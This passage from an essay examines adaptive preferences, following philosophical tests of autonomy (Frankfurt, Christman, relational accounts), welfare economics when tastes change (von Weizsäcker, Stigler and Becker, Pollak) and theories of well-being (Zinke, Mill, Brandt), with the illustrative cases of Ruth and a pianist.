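Other philosophers prefer to judge Ruth's want without first deciding what a good life contains. They ask whether she is *autonomous*, or self-governing, which requires that the wants she acts on are in some sense her own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one that moves her to act. A smoker who longs for a cigarette and wishes he didn't would fail this test. Ruth passes easily, because she wants to keep house and is glad to be that sort of woman. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife also passes. She wears what her husband likes and moves to a new city for his job without minding what she gives up.

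Frankfurt's test is too easy to pass. Suppose Ruth sometimes hates washing the dishes and is ashamed of hating it. Frankfurt's test would favour the shame because it is an attitude to her own desires. Marilyn Friedman suggests that the hatred may be the more independent attitude, because Ruth's family taught her the shame. Critics also imagine a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. The victim would pass because the test considers only how her attitudes fit together now.

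John Christman looks at how a preference developed to decide whether it is a person's own. In his early work, it is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. In his later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the preference if she thought critically about its history, either by judging it negatively or by recoiling from it emotionally. This later test differs from retrospective endorsement, in which a person approves of the upbringing itself.

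Christman's test can give surprising results for the pianist. If she learned that her parents had chosen the piano only to impress a rich uncle, she might be disgusted, and the disgust might spread to her playing. Ruth, however, might hear the full story of her childhood and say, "Of course they raised me for this, and I'm glad they did." Paul Benson raised this problem with a different example, an eighteen-year-old student who does well at everything but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics conclude that the test works worst where socialisation has been most thorough.

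Feminist philosophers have developed *relational* accounts of autonomy, which give other people a larger role. On some of these accounts, relationships help or hinder a person in developing the skills she needs to govern herself. Diana Meyers lists skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. She also distinguishes *local* autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, from *programmatic* autonomy, which concerns large questions such as whether to have children or a career. Ruth may be excellent at local decisions. She runs a tight budget, settles quarrels and knows when the butcher is cheating her. But nobody ever raised the question of whether she should spend her life this way, so she may never have decided to.

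Andrea Westlund asks instead whether a person is prepared to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two religious women who accept a subordinate role, only one of whom is willing to answer a critic's questions. Westlund considers that woman autonomous even if the critic does not change her mind. Ruth would meet this standard if she could tell her sister what she values about her life and respond to the reply, but not if she could only say that her husband decides such things.

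Marina Oshana judges autonomy entirely by conditions outside the person. In her view, an autonomous person must have real power over the important parts of her life. If Ruth's husband could stop her from taking the course, she lacks that power even though she doesn't want to take it. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader argues that accounts which make decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy lead to perverse conclusions. One danger is that if autonomy is what protects people from interference for their own good, the people whom society treats worst would also lose that protection.

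Oshana's account also answers a different question from the one about Ruth's wants. A husband's power to forbid something can make Ruth unfree without influencing what she wants. Meyers seems to come closest to explaining what is troubling about Ruth's upbringing, by identifying something the village failed to give her. The pianist's parents also chose for her, but she went to school, met people who did other things, and at some point could have stopped playing.

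### If the capacity to judge was also taught

Several of these tests ask what Ruth thinks, or would think, about her wants. But her parents also taught her how to think about wants. The objection runs as follows:

1. A learned want has authority only if the person endorses it by a judgement that itself has authority.
2. Her upbringing also shaped that judgement, so it has authority only if she endorses it by a further judgement.
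3. The further judgement needs endorsement for the same reason, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can make an endless series of judgements.
5. So no learned want has authority.

Someone who stops the series at the second or third judgement has to explain why that judgement needs no endorsement. Any explanation might apply equally to the original want.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is to reject the first premise and add conditions on how a person reflects, for instance that her reflection must be free from distorting influences or have the right kind of history. This stops the regress but brings back the original problem, since we now need to know which influences distort.

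Susan Wolf avoids this by asking whether a person's judgement can get things right. In her example, JoJo's father, a sadistic tyrant, has raised him to share his values. JoJo endorses his own cruelty at every level, but Wolf argues that he is not free because his childhood has left him unable to tell right from wrong. We could similarly ask whether Ruth would recognise a good reason to learn bookkeeping if someone showed her one. Answering that requires a view about which reasons are good, which brings back the disagreements that the tests of ownership were supposed to avoid.

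The regress is less damaging if we give up the idea that only an untaught judgement could be trusted. A girl can use the addition her teacher taught her to find a mistake in the teacher's own sums. Similarly, a child who learns at home to ask for reasons can, at fifteen, ask for reasons to believe her parents' religion. So the fact that Ruth's upbringing shaped her judgement matters less than what it equipped her to do. Her approval of her family's way of life shows little if they punished every awkward question, and more if they encouraged such questions.

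### Dorsey's red herring

Dale Dorsey thinks the whole discussion of adaptation is a distraction. His article *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) examines the main explanations of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* summarises him as arguing that some other consideration always explains the problem.

The injured runner described above adapted her wants to her options, and nobody minds. If Ruth learned to love housework from her grandmother, she never gave up wanting anything, yet people may still feel uneasy. If the unease is about a life without reading, it applies to anyone who cannot read. If it is about autonomy, it applies to anyone whose parents forbade her to think, whether or not her wants shrank to fit her options. Adding that Ruth's preference is adaptive does not help in either case.

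*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptation involves an error of its own. Suppose a woman prefers an economical car to one with a more elegant interior because she has a long drive to work, but the economical car sells out. She can sensibly buy the other one, but she has no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less than she thought, because her drive is as long as before. The fox makes a similar mistake when he decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, which is only a reason to stop jumping.

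This identifies something wrong with the fox but not with the runner, and it explains why Elster's example is so memorable. But accepting it still means granting much of Dorsey's position, because not every adaptive preference contains the error, and it is hard to see why the error should matter much to anyone else. A man who misses a promotion and tells himself that he never liked managing people may be reasoning badly, but that does not give his employer the right to promote him against his will. David Enoch takes a similar view in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). He thinks adaptive preferences are typically irrational, because people form them for the wrong kind of reasons, but he doubts that this matters morally or politically.

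### Injustice and the way it shapes a want

Enoch's criterion is whether the preference is autonomous, and it is not if an injustice played the right kind of role in causing it. This finally distinguishes Ruth clearly from the pianist. If taking girls out of school at eleven was unjust and caused Ruth to lose interest in books, her lack of interest is not autonomous. The pianist's parents were strict but did her no injustice.

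Much depends, however, on what "appropriate role" means. A lawyer may have devoted her life to equal rights because a café refused to serve her when she was nine. An injustice caused her preference, but nobody would take it less seriously for that reason.

Richard Pettigrew tries to say which causal routes matter in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He asks when a person's consent permits others to do what they otherwise may not. In one of his cases, a friend offers you an ornament you have admired. She sincerely wants others to have what they want, but she came to want this because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong to take the ornament, though much less wrong than if you had threatened her. In another case, a patient agrees to dangerous surgery because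 everything in his society, from films to school lessons, has taught him that only productive lives have value.

Pettigrew then describes Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind. Holt comes to see games of make-believe, which had seemed dull, as a way of growing close to the child, and discipline as a way of helping the child find out who to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective, even though Holt would never have formed the preference behind it without unjust pressure.

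He attributes the difference to how much room each process leaves for the person's own agency. Someone who, to avoid punishment, comes to want what her family demands has little room to decide otherwise. A patient who has met only one view of what makes a life valuable may have that room but lacks the alternatives he would need to use it. Injustice forced Holt into parenthood, but Holt then paid close attention to the child and reached a new view of what raising a child is like.

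This fits well with what MacIntyre and Callard say about learning to value an activity by taking part in it. It also explains why the pianist's want seems sound, since years at the keyboard gave her detailed knowledge of what she came to love.

Holt is a less convincing example than the pianist. A parent cannot undo the choice to have a child, and someone who is stuck with a choice has a strong motive to find good things in it. Holt's new view of make-believe games may come from attention, or it may be sour grapes in reverse, where a person decides that the only available option is a good one. Pettigrew treats rationalising past choices as a separate mechanism, but an observer, and perhaps Holt too, would have trouble telling the two apart.

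Ruth's upbringing probably worked in all of these ways at once. Her aunts' mockery discouraged other ambitions, she never met a woman who kept accounts for a living, and she learned over decades of close attention what is satisfying about a well-run house. On Pettigrew's view, her love of the work therefore has a good deal of authority, and her lack of interest in anything else has less. That seems right, and it is more useful than a single verdict on what she wants.

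Other recent work looks beyond the individual. A paper in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) proposes that adaptive preferences involve "second-order domination" when some social groups have disproportionate influence over how those preferences form. It compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who prevents her subjects from dominating one another but dominates them all herself. The proposal resembles Hayek's concession about producers who could determine what people want, and it would count against the village elders even if they meant well. It would need an exception for parents, who have disproportionate influence over any small child. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) asks doctors to consider how a patient's circumstances made a preference intelligible to her long before she reached the clinic, rather than assess it in isolation.

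Satisfying a want with a bad history may still be good for the person. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that theorists of well-being should neither erase or replace such wants nor limit a person's well-being to satisfying them. Ruth would enjoy a better stove whatever made her love cooking, and withholding it until she had examined her childhood would not show her respect.

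A doubtful refusal also does not amount to consent. If the village had little right to shape Ruth's wants as it did, her sister has no obvious right to enrol her in bookkeeping without asking. The sister could instead take Ruth to a class, introduce her to a woman who earns her living by bookkeeping, and make the offer again in the spring. If Ruth still says no, her refusal will carry more weight than the first one did, because she will have seen what she is turning down.

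## Measuring welfare when preferences change

Ruth's sister can take Ruth to a class and see how she reacts, while an economist advising a government on whether to keep girls like Ruth in school until sixteen has to judge the policy for thousands of people. The usual test is whether the policy gives them more of what they want, but girls who stay in school will want different things from girls who leave at eleven. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares using this test to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table.

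Von Weizsäcker thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held so stubbornly to the assumption of fixed preferences. They wanted to judge an economy by what its members want, not by what officials think worth having, and they saw no way to do so if the economy changes those wants. But he adds that changing preferences can still serve as a measuring rod for someone who knows how they change. A surveyor can correct for a steel tape that expands in the heat if she knows the temperature.

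The simplest response is to treat the girl with lessons and the girl without them as two people. Economists could then approve a school policy as a Pareto improvement if it is better under both of the preference rankings a pupil might end up with. This works for mending the school roof, which future pianists and future footballers both want, but it doesn't settle how to divide the timetable between music and football, where their preferences conflict.

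### When wants fit what is on offer

Economists generally judge that an economy performs well if it produces what people want in the proportions they want it. Herbert Gintis objected that a close fit between wants and production may show only that people have adjusted their wants. For example, children in a town with twelve football pitches and no music room might grow up playing football, and as adults want football and be able to play it. They would report in a survey that they were well satisfied, but so would people raised in a town with twelve music rooms and no pitch, so the survey cannot show that either town chose well.

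In a passage quoted by Albert and Hahnel, Gintis writes that if people formed their preferences while preparing to take part in certain institutions, using those preferences to justify the institutions means making "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". The economist Robert Pollak made a similar point about the standard theorem that competitive markets give people what they want, within the limits of resources and other people's wants. If tastes are malleable enough, he wrote, people may just be coming to want what they get.

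Unlike Elster's fox, people can knowingly shift their preferences towards whatever is cheap. Albert and Hahnel show that someone who expects concert tickets to become expensive has a reason to spend less time now developing a taste for concerts.

Gintis also thought that a market economy would have several possible futures if preferences change. If everyone expects football to be cheap, they learn to love football, and the expectation may come true. He concluded that a planning board would have to choose between these futures. Albert and Hahnel reply that no board is needed if people have perfect foresight, meaning that each person knows what everything will cost and how each activity will change her. She then chooses between whole lives, including the tastes she would have at each age, and her ranking of whole lives does not change. The usual proof that competitive markets are efficient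 therefore applies to lives as it does to ordinary goods. In any equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market, nobody can have a life she ranks higher unless someone else gets a life he ranks lower.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions fit childhood badly. The theorem requires people to know how their choices will change their preferences, and no seven-year-old knows how ten years of piano lessons would change her. It also requires that nobody's choices affect other people except through prices, but parents who choose a child's lessons may affect what she wants for the rest of her life. And to rank whole lives, Albert and Hahnel add up the satisfaction a person gets in each period, whatever her tastes are at the time. This assumes a common scale for the pleasure a footballer takes in football and the pleasure the same person would have taken in music, and the lack of such a scale was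 a large part of the original problem.

Albert and Hahnel do not offer the result as a defence of actual markets. They then consider what happens when one price is wrong, for example when concert tickets cost more than it costs society to provide the concerts. People go to fewer concerts. Because they foresee the price, they also take fewer music lessons, so they enjoy concerts less and want even fewer tickets later. The error grows each year. It also becomes harder to see, because an economist who takes people's present wants as given finds a population that doesn't much care for concerts.

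### Fixed tastes and growing skills

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) deny that the preferences used to measure welfare change at all. They propose that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When people's behaviour changes, they argue, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, even if it is hard to observe.

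The clearest example is music, since the more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. Stigler and Becker explain this without any change in taste. What a listener wants is not hours at the concert hall but the appreciation of music, which she produces for herself out of time and skill:

satisfaction = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S).

Here M is the amount of music appreciation, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she spends on music, and S is the skill she has built up through education and earlier listening. U never changes. Suppose an hour of her time is worth £12. As a beginner she gets two units of appreciation from an hour of Bach, so each unit costs her £6. After years of listening she gets six units from the same hour, so each unit costs £2. She consumes more music appreciation because it has become cheaper, just as people buy more pears when the price of pears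 falls.

If this is right, the pianist ranked combinations of M and Z the same way before and after her lessons, and the lessons reduced how much Z she had to give up to get more M. An economist could then judge the lessons like any other investment, by comparing what she gave up for them with the extra appreciation they brought.

Stigler and Becker say that their general thesis cannot be proved directly and want readers to judge it by how much it explains, but they make some predictions that researchers could check. In their model, listening to music increases a person's capacity to enjoy it later, while each use of heroin reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria. A person's heroin use grows over time only if she hardly cuts back on euphoria as it becomes more expensive to produce. Time spent on music is more likely to grow if people respond strongly to the falling cost of enjoying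 it. A tax should therefore have little effect on how much heroin addicts use, while a comparable rise in the cost of music should make music lovers cut back a lot.

They also predict that older people will change less than younger ones when their surroundings change permanently, because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. This prediction fits the general finding that children's preferences are easier to change than adults'. But having fewer years left explains less well why lessons in patience seem to work at eight but not at twenty-five, when most people still have several decades ahead of them.

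If one of these predictions failed, a defender could keep the thesis by supposing that some other skill was involved. A commentary in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, because they treat each one as a change in "consumption capital", their name for accumulated skill. To meet this complaint, researchers would have to measure the skill separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, for instance by testing people's ability to hear wrong notes and follow a melody. But a piano tuner might get a perfect score and still choose not to listen to music in his free time. A defender could reply that the tuner lacks the further skill of being moved by what he hears, but that skill would be very hard to distinguish from liking music.

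### Steps that each look like an improvement

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and looks for a ranking that stays the same anyway. Write u(a | b) for how highly a person ranks life a once she is used to life b. His idea is to look at a series of changes, each of which she welcomes by the tastes she has when she makes it. He calls this an *improvement sequence*:

u(x₁ | x₀) > u(x₀ | x₀), then u(x₂ | x₁) > u(x₁ | x₁), and so on.

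Suppose a girl who plays football every day would refuse to give it up for the piano, but would happily swap one training session a week for a lesson. Once she is used to that, she would like to swap another, and after some years she has a life of music. Von Weizsäcker proposes that the life of music is in a sense better if a series of welcome steps like these, an "improvement sequence", leads from football to music and none leads back. He supports this with his Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they do not expect to end up back where they started.

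The proposal would be useless if people could go round in circles, because each life on the circle would then count as better than itself. Von Weizsäcker argues that circles cannot arise, under certain assumptions, if people come to value more highly what they already have:

if u(y | x) > u(x | x), then u(y | y) > u(x | y).

Someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after she moves there. He calls such preferences "adaptive", but *status-quo-favouring* is a clearer name. Fixed preferences are a special case.

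This rule prevents a person from going somewhere and coming straight back, but it allows longer circles. Von Weizsäcker shows this with an abstract example, which we can put in terms of holidays. A man who is used to the seaside ranks the mountains first, the sea second and cities last. Once he is used to the mountains, he ranks cities first, the mountains second and the sea last. Once he is used to cities, he ranks the sea first, cities second and the mountains last. He never wants to go back to the place he has just left, but he welcomes each move from the sea to the mountains, from the mountains to cities, and from cities back to the sea.

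To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker needs further assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in what is on offer never overturns a clear preference. More of everything must always be better. A new habit must also shift a person's trade-off between two goods in a consistent direction, so that it does not push her towards music at one level of consumption and towards football at another. For more than two goods, he also assumes that if she can get from x to z via y, she can get there via some mixture of x and z. His first theorem is that, under these assumptions, people with status-quo-favouring preferences never return to where they started through a series of changes they prefer at each step.

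The full proof is long, but he gives a special case that shows the idea. Suppose we could measure satisfaction on one scale however tastes changed, and that people always got at least as much satisfaction from a life once they were used to it. The girl gets 5 from football. Adding a weekly lesson would give her 6 straight away and 7 once she is used to it. A life of music would then give her 8, and later 9. Her satisfaction rises at every step, and she will not complete the circle by returning to football, because football gave her 5 when she was used to it and can give her no more now.

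Conversely, his second theorem states that if no improvement sequence is circular, some function V gives each life a fixed score, such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. An economist could in principle work out V from what people buy in the long run. She would keep someone's prices and income the same until his tastes had settled, note what he bought, and then repeat this at other prices. If his settled purchases contradicted one another, like those of the woman buying apples and pears, she could construct a circular improvement sequence. The theorem assumes there are no such sequences, so a single ranking fits all his settled purchases. V does not change when his tastes do, so it can be used to compare his welfare before and after they change.

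Von Weizsäcker first proved a version of this for two goods in 1971. Pollak and Ahmad El-Safty later showed that with more goods, V exists only in special cases. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that nobody followed up his idea because many theorists thought it could not be extended. His later theorems cover any number of goods, but only for people who meet his assumptions. The summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker 2014) states that welfare economics has a basis "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. But the man with the three holidays has adaptive preferences in this sense and still goes in circles, so the "if" depends on the extra assumptions.

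### The piano sold and bought back

To show that people's preferences favour the status quo, von Weizsäcker imagines someone with the opposite tendency. A man owns a piano and sells it for 500 euros. Now that he has no piano, he values one more highly, so he buys a similar piano for 700. Then somebody gives him 200 euros, and he is back where he began, although he welcomed every step. If many people were like this, dealers could make a living trading with them. Von Weizsäcker expects people to notice that they keep losing money and change their behaviour. He also cites experiments in which people who had been given a coffee mug valued it more highly than people who had not.

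The example shows why a general tendency to want whatever one lacks would be harmful, but not that people always favour what they have. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), criticises a similar argument by von Weizsäcker for considering only these two possibilities. A person might have both tendencies, growing more attached to her friends every year while getting tired of her wallpaper.

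Von Weizsäcker also claims that education presupposes status-quo-favouring preferences. Parents make a child play the piano because they expect her to like it as an adult. If preferences worked the other way, people who had learned the piano would dislike playing, and people who had never learned would long to play but not know how. He writes that education "as our civilization knows it" would then be inconceivable.

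This overstates how much education depends on changing tastes. Many parents want their children to learn arithmetic whether or not they end up enjoying it. His definition also gives parents less assurance than he suggests. It rules out a child who would have preferred the piano to football without piano lessons but prefers football because of them, while still allowing a child who prefers football either way, as someone with fixed preferences might. Status-quo-favouring preferences therefore ensure that lessons will not backfire in this way, but they do not ensure that lessons will lead a child to prefer the piano.

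### Small steps to three packs a day

Pollak had a more serious objection, which Albert and Hahnel quote. In his example, a non-smoker would rather not smoke than smoke three packs a day, but he would rather smoke half a pack than none. Once he is used to half a pack, he would still refuse three, but he would like a whole one. He continues in this way until he smokes three packs a day. He welcomed every step, so V is higher for three packs than for none, but Pollak was "loath to conclude" that the man is better off. He thought that someone who accepts the small steps but refuses the large one has failed to understand how habits form.

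Vanberg has a similar doubt about the Improvement Axiom. He writes that it is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol and tobacco.

Von Weizsäcker also discusses a smoker, one who could reach a better life by an improvement path but lacks the willpower to follow it. If cigarette advertising made the man a smoker, von Weizsäcker argues, that advertising lacks legitimacy. Most people would want this verdict, but it follows only if the smoker would welcome each step towards smoking less and would not have welcomed each step towards smoking more. If he would welcome the steps in both directions, they form a circle and V does not exist. If he would welcome only the steps towards smoking more, as in Pollak's example, V ranks smoking higher.

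The smoker and the girl who moved from football to music would both have refused the whole change at the start, but each approved of every small step. Approval of each step therefore cannot explain why her change is good and his is bad.

Pollak also considered testing whether a person would make the change if she took full account of its effect on her later tastes. A man who foresaw where smoking half a pack would lead might well refuse the first cigarette. Pollak rejected this test because his model describes people who do not look ahead, and he found it inconsistent to judge them as if they did. Albert and Hahnel think it is the right test for welfare, regardless of how people behave.

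The test allows for people's preferences about their own tastes. Gintis gives the example of someone who would like to value poetry more, because poetry costs little and the people who love it seem to get a lot out of it. Such a person could foresee how her tastes would change and still go ahead. But a seven-year-old who understood exactly what ten years of piano practice involved might refuse to start, because she would judge those years by her current tastes. If we ask her to give full weight to her later enjoyment, we have to decide how much weight that is.

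### When the end depends on the start

In his main theorems about V, von Weizsäcker assumes that people with the same income and prices always settle on the same purchases, whatever tastes they started with. He admits this may be false. Two sisters might each have £100 a month to spend on going out. One had music lessons as a child and goes to concerts, and the other played football and goes to matches. Neither would welcome a small change, so both may keep these habits for life, even if V is higher for concerts.

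For two goods, von Weizsäcker says he can still derive V in such a case if no improvement sequence is circular. There may be a series of welcome steps from matches to concerts, but the football fan can't afford all of them. She might have to go to both for a year, at £130 a month, before she was happy to drop some of the matches. She could borrow the money, but she probably doesn't know she has this option.

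A free music lesson at school works rather like the loan, since it lets a child try music without first giving up something she likes. Ruth's sister could do something similar by looking after the children while Ruth attends a class.

It is hard to tell whether V is higher at the end, because an economist would have to know how people would react at each point along routes that hardly anyone takes. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of health care, where the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system. He suspects that the three systems differ in V, so that two of the countries could do better, but he does not identify them.

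His theory also leaves out much of what happens in childhood. In his model, once a person is used to a way of life, her tastes depend only on that life. Two women who have lived the same way for long enough will want the same things, even if only one had ten years of piano lessons as a child. Upbringing can affect adults only by leading them into different adult lives. The main model also ignores the influence of other people, although von Weizsäcker expects imitation to work much like habit. An economist who wanted to use V to judge schools would first have to add the influence of parents, teachers and classmates.

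Von Weizsäcker relies on people's later approval when he defends markets. He argues that entrepreneurs often launch products that most people would have voted against, and that customers then come to like them. He gives Steve Jobs as an example of someone who anticipated this, and he treats the customers' later purchases as agreement that the product was an improvement. But Gintis's objection applies here too. People whose preferences favour the status quo tend to approve of whatever they have got used to, including a village custom of taking girls out of school at eleven. Approval before each step is better evidence than approval afterwards, but the smoker also approved each step in advance.

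### Choices instead of rankings

Vanberg worries that a government might use V to justify coercion. Suppose V is higher for z than for x, but someone used to x would refuse to move straight to z. If V shows what is truly better for her, it seems that officials could make her move, "as when a parent forces her child to play the piano". Von Weizsäcker himself describes liberty as a situation in which a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. Vanberg replies that someone who values liberty in this way does not need V, because he can let people choose without knowing which option is better for them.

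The economist Viktor Vanberg asks whether people chose freely and with good information, rather than how well their preferences are satisfied. He calls this position *choice individualism*. On this view, changing preferences pose no special problem, since people can only ever choose by the preferences they have at the time. The economist Robert Sugden takes the related view that a good arrangement gives people more opportunities, whatever they turn out to want.

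Von Weizsäcker's comparison with voting helps their case. A ballot has to be counted even if political scientists can explain it by the voter's age, job and parents' opinions. But an election decides who will govern, and its result doesn't prove that the voters' lives will go better. Choice individualists can likewise explain why we should respect Ruth's refusal, but they can't tell us whether her schooling was good for her.

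It is also somewhat unclear how much people's choices express their preferences. Scott Halpern and his colleagues (2013) asked seriously ill patients to record whether they would want care aimed at comfort or at extending life. The form had comfort already ticked for some patients, life extension for others, and neither for the rest. When comfort was ticked in advance, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 43 per cent when life extension was ticked and a share in between when neither was. The researchers then told the patients that their form had been assigned at random, explained how it could have influenced them, and let them change their answers, but only two out of 132 did.

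These patients were free to choose, and by the end they were well informed about the influence on them. Yet many of their choices apparently depended on which form they had been given. Perhaps they had no settled preference beforehand, or quickly grew attached to what they had picked, as von Weizsäcker would expect. Viktor Vanberg can still say that doctors should do what the patients asked. But whoever designs the form needs some other reason for ticking either box in advance, or neither.

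A school has much more influence over choices than the design of a form does, because by the time its pupils are old enough for anyone to treat their choices as final, it has spent ten years influencing what they will choose. Sugden's standard gives a school somewhat more guidance. A girl who has learned both football and the piano can do more with a free evening than a girl who has learned only one. But a school week has room for only a few subjects, and counting opportunities does not show which ones are worth having.

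### A separate score for character

Some economists have concluded that preferences alone cannot settle such questions. In *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences*, Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi combine the usual measure of welfare, which depends on how well people satisfy their preferences, with a *moral evaluation function*, which ranks outcomes purely by virtue. Society then maximises the combined measure. They simulate a model in which generations are linked by altruism and people's patience can change, and find that maximising ordinary welfare may lead to an outcome that a society valuing virtue would not want.

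The second function can change a decision. Suppose pupils at one school score 10 on welfare and 2 on virtue, while pupils at another score 9 and 6. The first school ranks higher on welfare alone. But if welfare counts for three quarters of the total and virtue for one quarter, the first school gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and the second gets 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.25, so the second ranks higher.

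The virtue score uses a standard that does not come from the pupils' preferences, so it stays the same whatever they come to want. This avoids the problem of the changing rod, at least for that part of the total. But someone has to decide which traits are virtues and how much they count, which is the kind of judgement that Robbins wanted economists to leave to others. The people who decide will also have learned their values somewhere. A society that admires patience will give a high score to a school that teaches it, and pupils who learn patience there will probably grow up to agree with that score.

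## Theories of well-being that correct or replace actual desires

Economists who add a separate score for virtue leave the preference part of the total unchanged. Philosophers of well-being ask the prior question of whether satisfying a want is good for the person who has it and, if so, which wants count. The desire theory, on which all wants count, is the simplest answer, but it also has the most trouble with the fact that other people can teach us what to want.

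### Changing the world or changing the want

A want is satisfied when the world matches it, so one can satisfy it by changing either the world or the want. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, imagines Ann, who has a banana and would rather have an apple. Someone who wants to help can find her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Similarly, a starving man could get food, or he could come to want death. Nobody would seriously propose the latter, but it is hard to explain why not if satisfied wants are all that is good for him.

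Suppose a girl's desire to play the piano has a strength of 8 and her desire to play football has a strength of 3. Her town has a pitch but no piano. If the council buys a piano, the strengths of her satisfied desires add up to 11. If a coach instead persuades her to stop wanting to play the piano and raises her desire to play football to 11, the total is the same and the council saves the cost of a piano.

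Zinke thinks it is sometimes acceptable to change someone's wants. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents could reasonably try to interest her in painting or punk music instead. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to go to the mountains or the sea, one of them needs to change what they want.

One might object that people also have wants about their wants. Ann may want nobody to tamper with her dream of being a pop star, so changing the dream would frustrate her. Zinke replies that a sufficiently thorough manipulator would change this higher want first, and could then change the dream without frustrating her. Zinke also imagines a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied wants and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday,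 the machine would make her strongly want that to be so. Everyone who used the machine would have as much satisfaction as possible, yet most people would refuse to use it.

Ruth's village did something similar more slowly. It had little to offer girls except housework, and it taught them to want housework.

Zinke considers a rule that would keep people out of the machine, which is to satisfy the wants people actually have and change them only when that is impossible. She doubts that anyone can justify the rule by satisfaction alone. Its appeal seems to come from a value like autonomy, which the theory was supposed to do without. The rule also has an awkward result for education. At seven, the pianist wanted to go outside, and her parents could have let her, so under the rule they should have done that rather than try to change what she wanted.

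Zinke compares her machine to a less radical case of Derek Parfit's, an offer of an addictive drug with a free lifetime supply. The addict would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, and he would get one. Parfit suggested that a desire theorist could avoid approving of this by counting only *global* preferences, which concern how a person's life should go as a whole. Most people would rather not live as addicts, even with a reliable supply. But Ruth's wish to spend her life looking after her family is also a global preference, and her upbringing probably shaped it more than it shaped her taste in soup.

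### Judges who have tried both

A more promising repair is to count only wants that would survive some kind of correction. John Stuart Mill offered an early model, although he held that pleasure, not the satisfaction of wants, makes a life good. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. A pig or a fool might disagree with Socrates about which pleasures are higher, but Mill discounted their opinions because they know only their own kind of pleasure.

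Mill's test corrects for one effect of upbringing, ignorance. Ruth left school at eleven and has hardly read a book, so by this standard her preference for cooking over reading doesn't show that cooking is the better pleasure. But a competent judge must be able to enjoy both pleasures, and Mill knew that this takes education. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, and thought it was easily lost if a person's occupation and company didn't exercise it. The judges must therefore have had the kind of upbringing whose results they are supposed to assess.

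Agreement among competent judges may also be misleading. Suppose 100 children take piano lessons, 70 give up before they can hear what makes a phrase good, and 27 of the remaining 30 prefer music to football. Nine in ten judges then favour music, but perhaps only because most of the children who disliked it never qualified to judge.

Steve Petersen, a philosopher who defends making artificial servants, argues in *Designing People to Serve* that the verdict of Mill's judges depends heavily on their own tastes. Someone with an inborn passion for laundry could watch a fine production of Shakespeare and still prefer doing laundry. Since Mill goes by the majority, enough such people would change which pleasures count as higher. The same would apply to a country that sent every child to a conservatoire.

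Mill could reply that the judges detect which pleasures are better but do not make them better. Then it would not matter if a majority acquired odd tastes, because they could be mistaken. But Mill would have to give up the idea that preferences determine what is good, and he would need another account of what makes one pleasure better than another.

### Desires that survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to correct desires without judging what is worth wanting. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he describes *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts about something she wants, at the times when they could affect her. Nobody may praise or blame her, reward her, or tell her what she ought to want. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, or if the process would produce it.

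Brandt discussed desires instilled by culture. Parents can attach a feeling to a thing by the way they talk about it, so that a boy learns to despise plumbing without having met a plumber. Brandt called such attitudes artificial when experience of the thing itself could not have produced them. He also criticised attitudes that depend on false beliefs or on generalising from untypical examples, as when one bad dog makes a child hate all dogs. Another fault he listed was the exaggerated value people put on what they lacked when they were young. He expected these attitudes to weaken with enough exposure to the facts, much as a conditioned fear fades when nothing bad follows.

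This gives a plausible result for Ruth. Her aunts' laughter taught her to find other ambitions ridiculous, and that reaction might wear off if she kept picturing what a bookkeeper does all day and what a woman can do with her own money. Her love of cooking would probably survive because it comes from decades of cooking, and the pianist's love of the piano would survive for the same reason.

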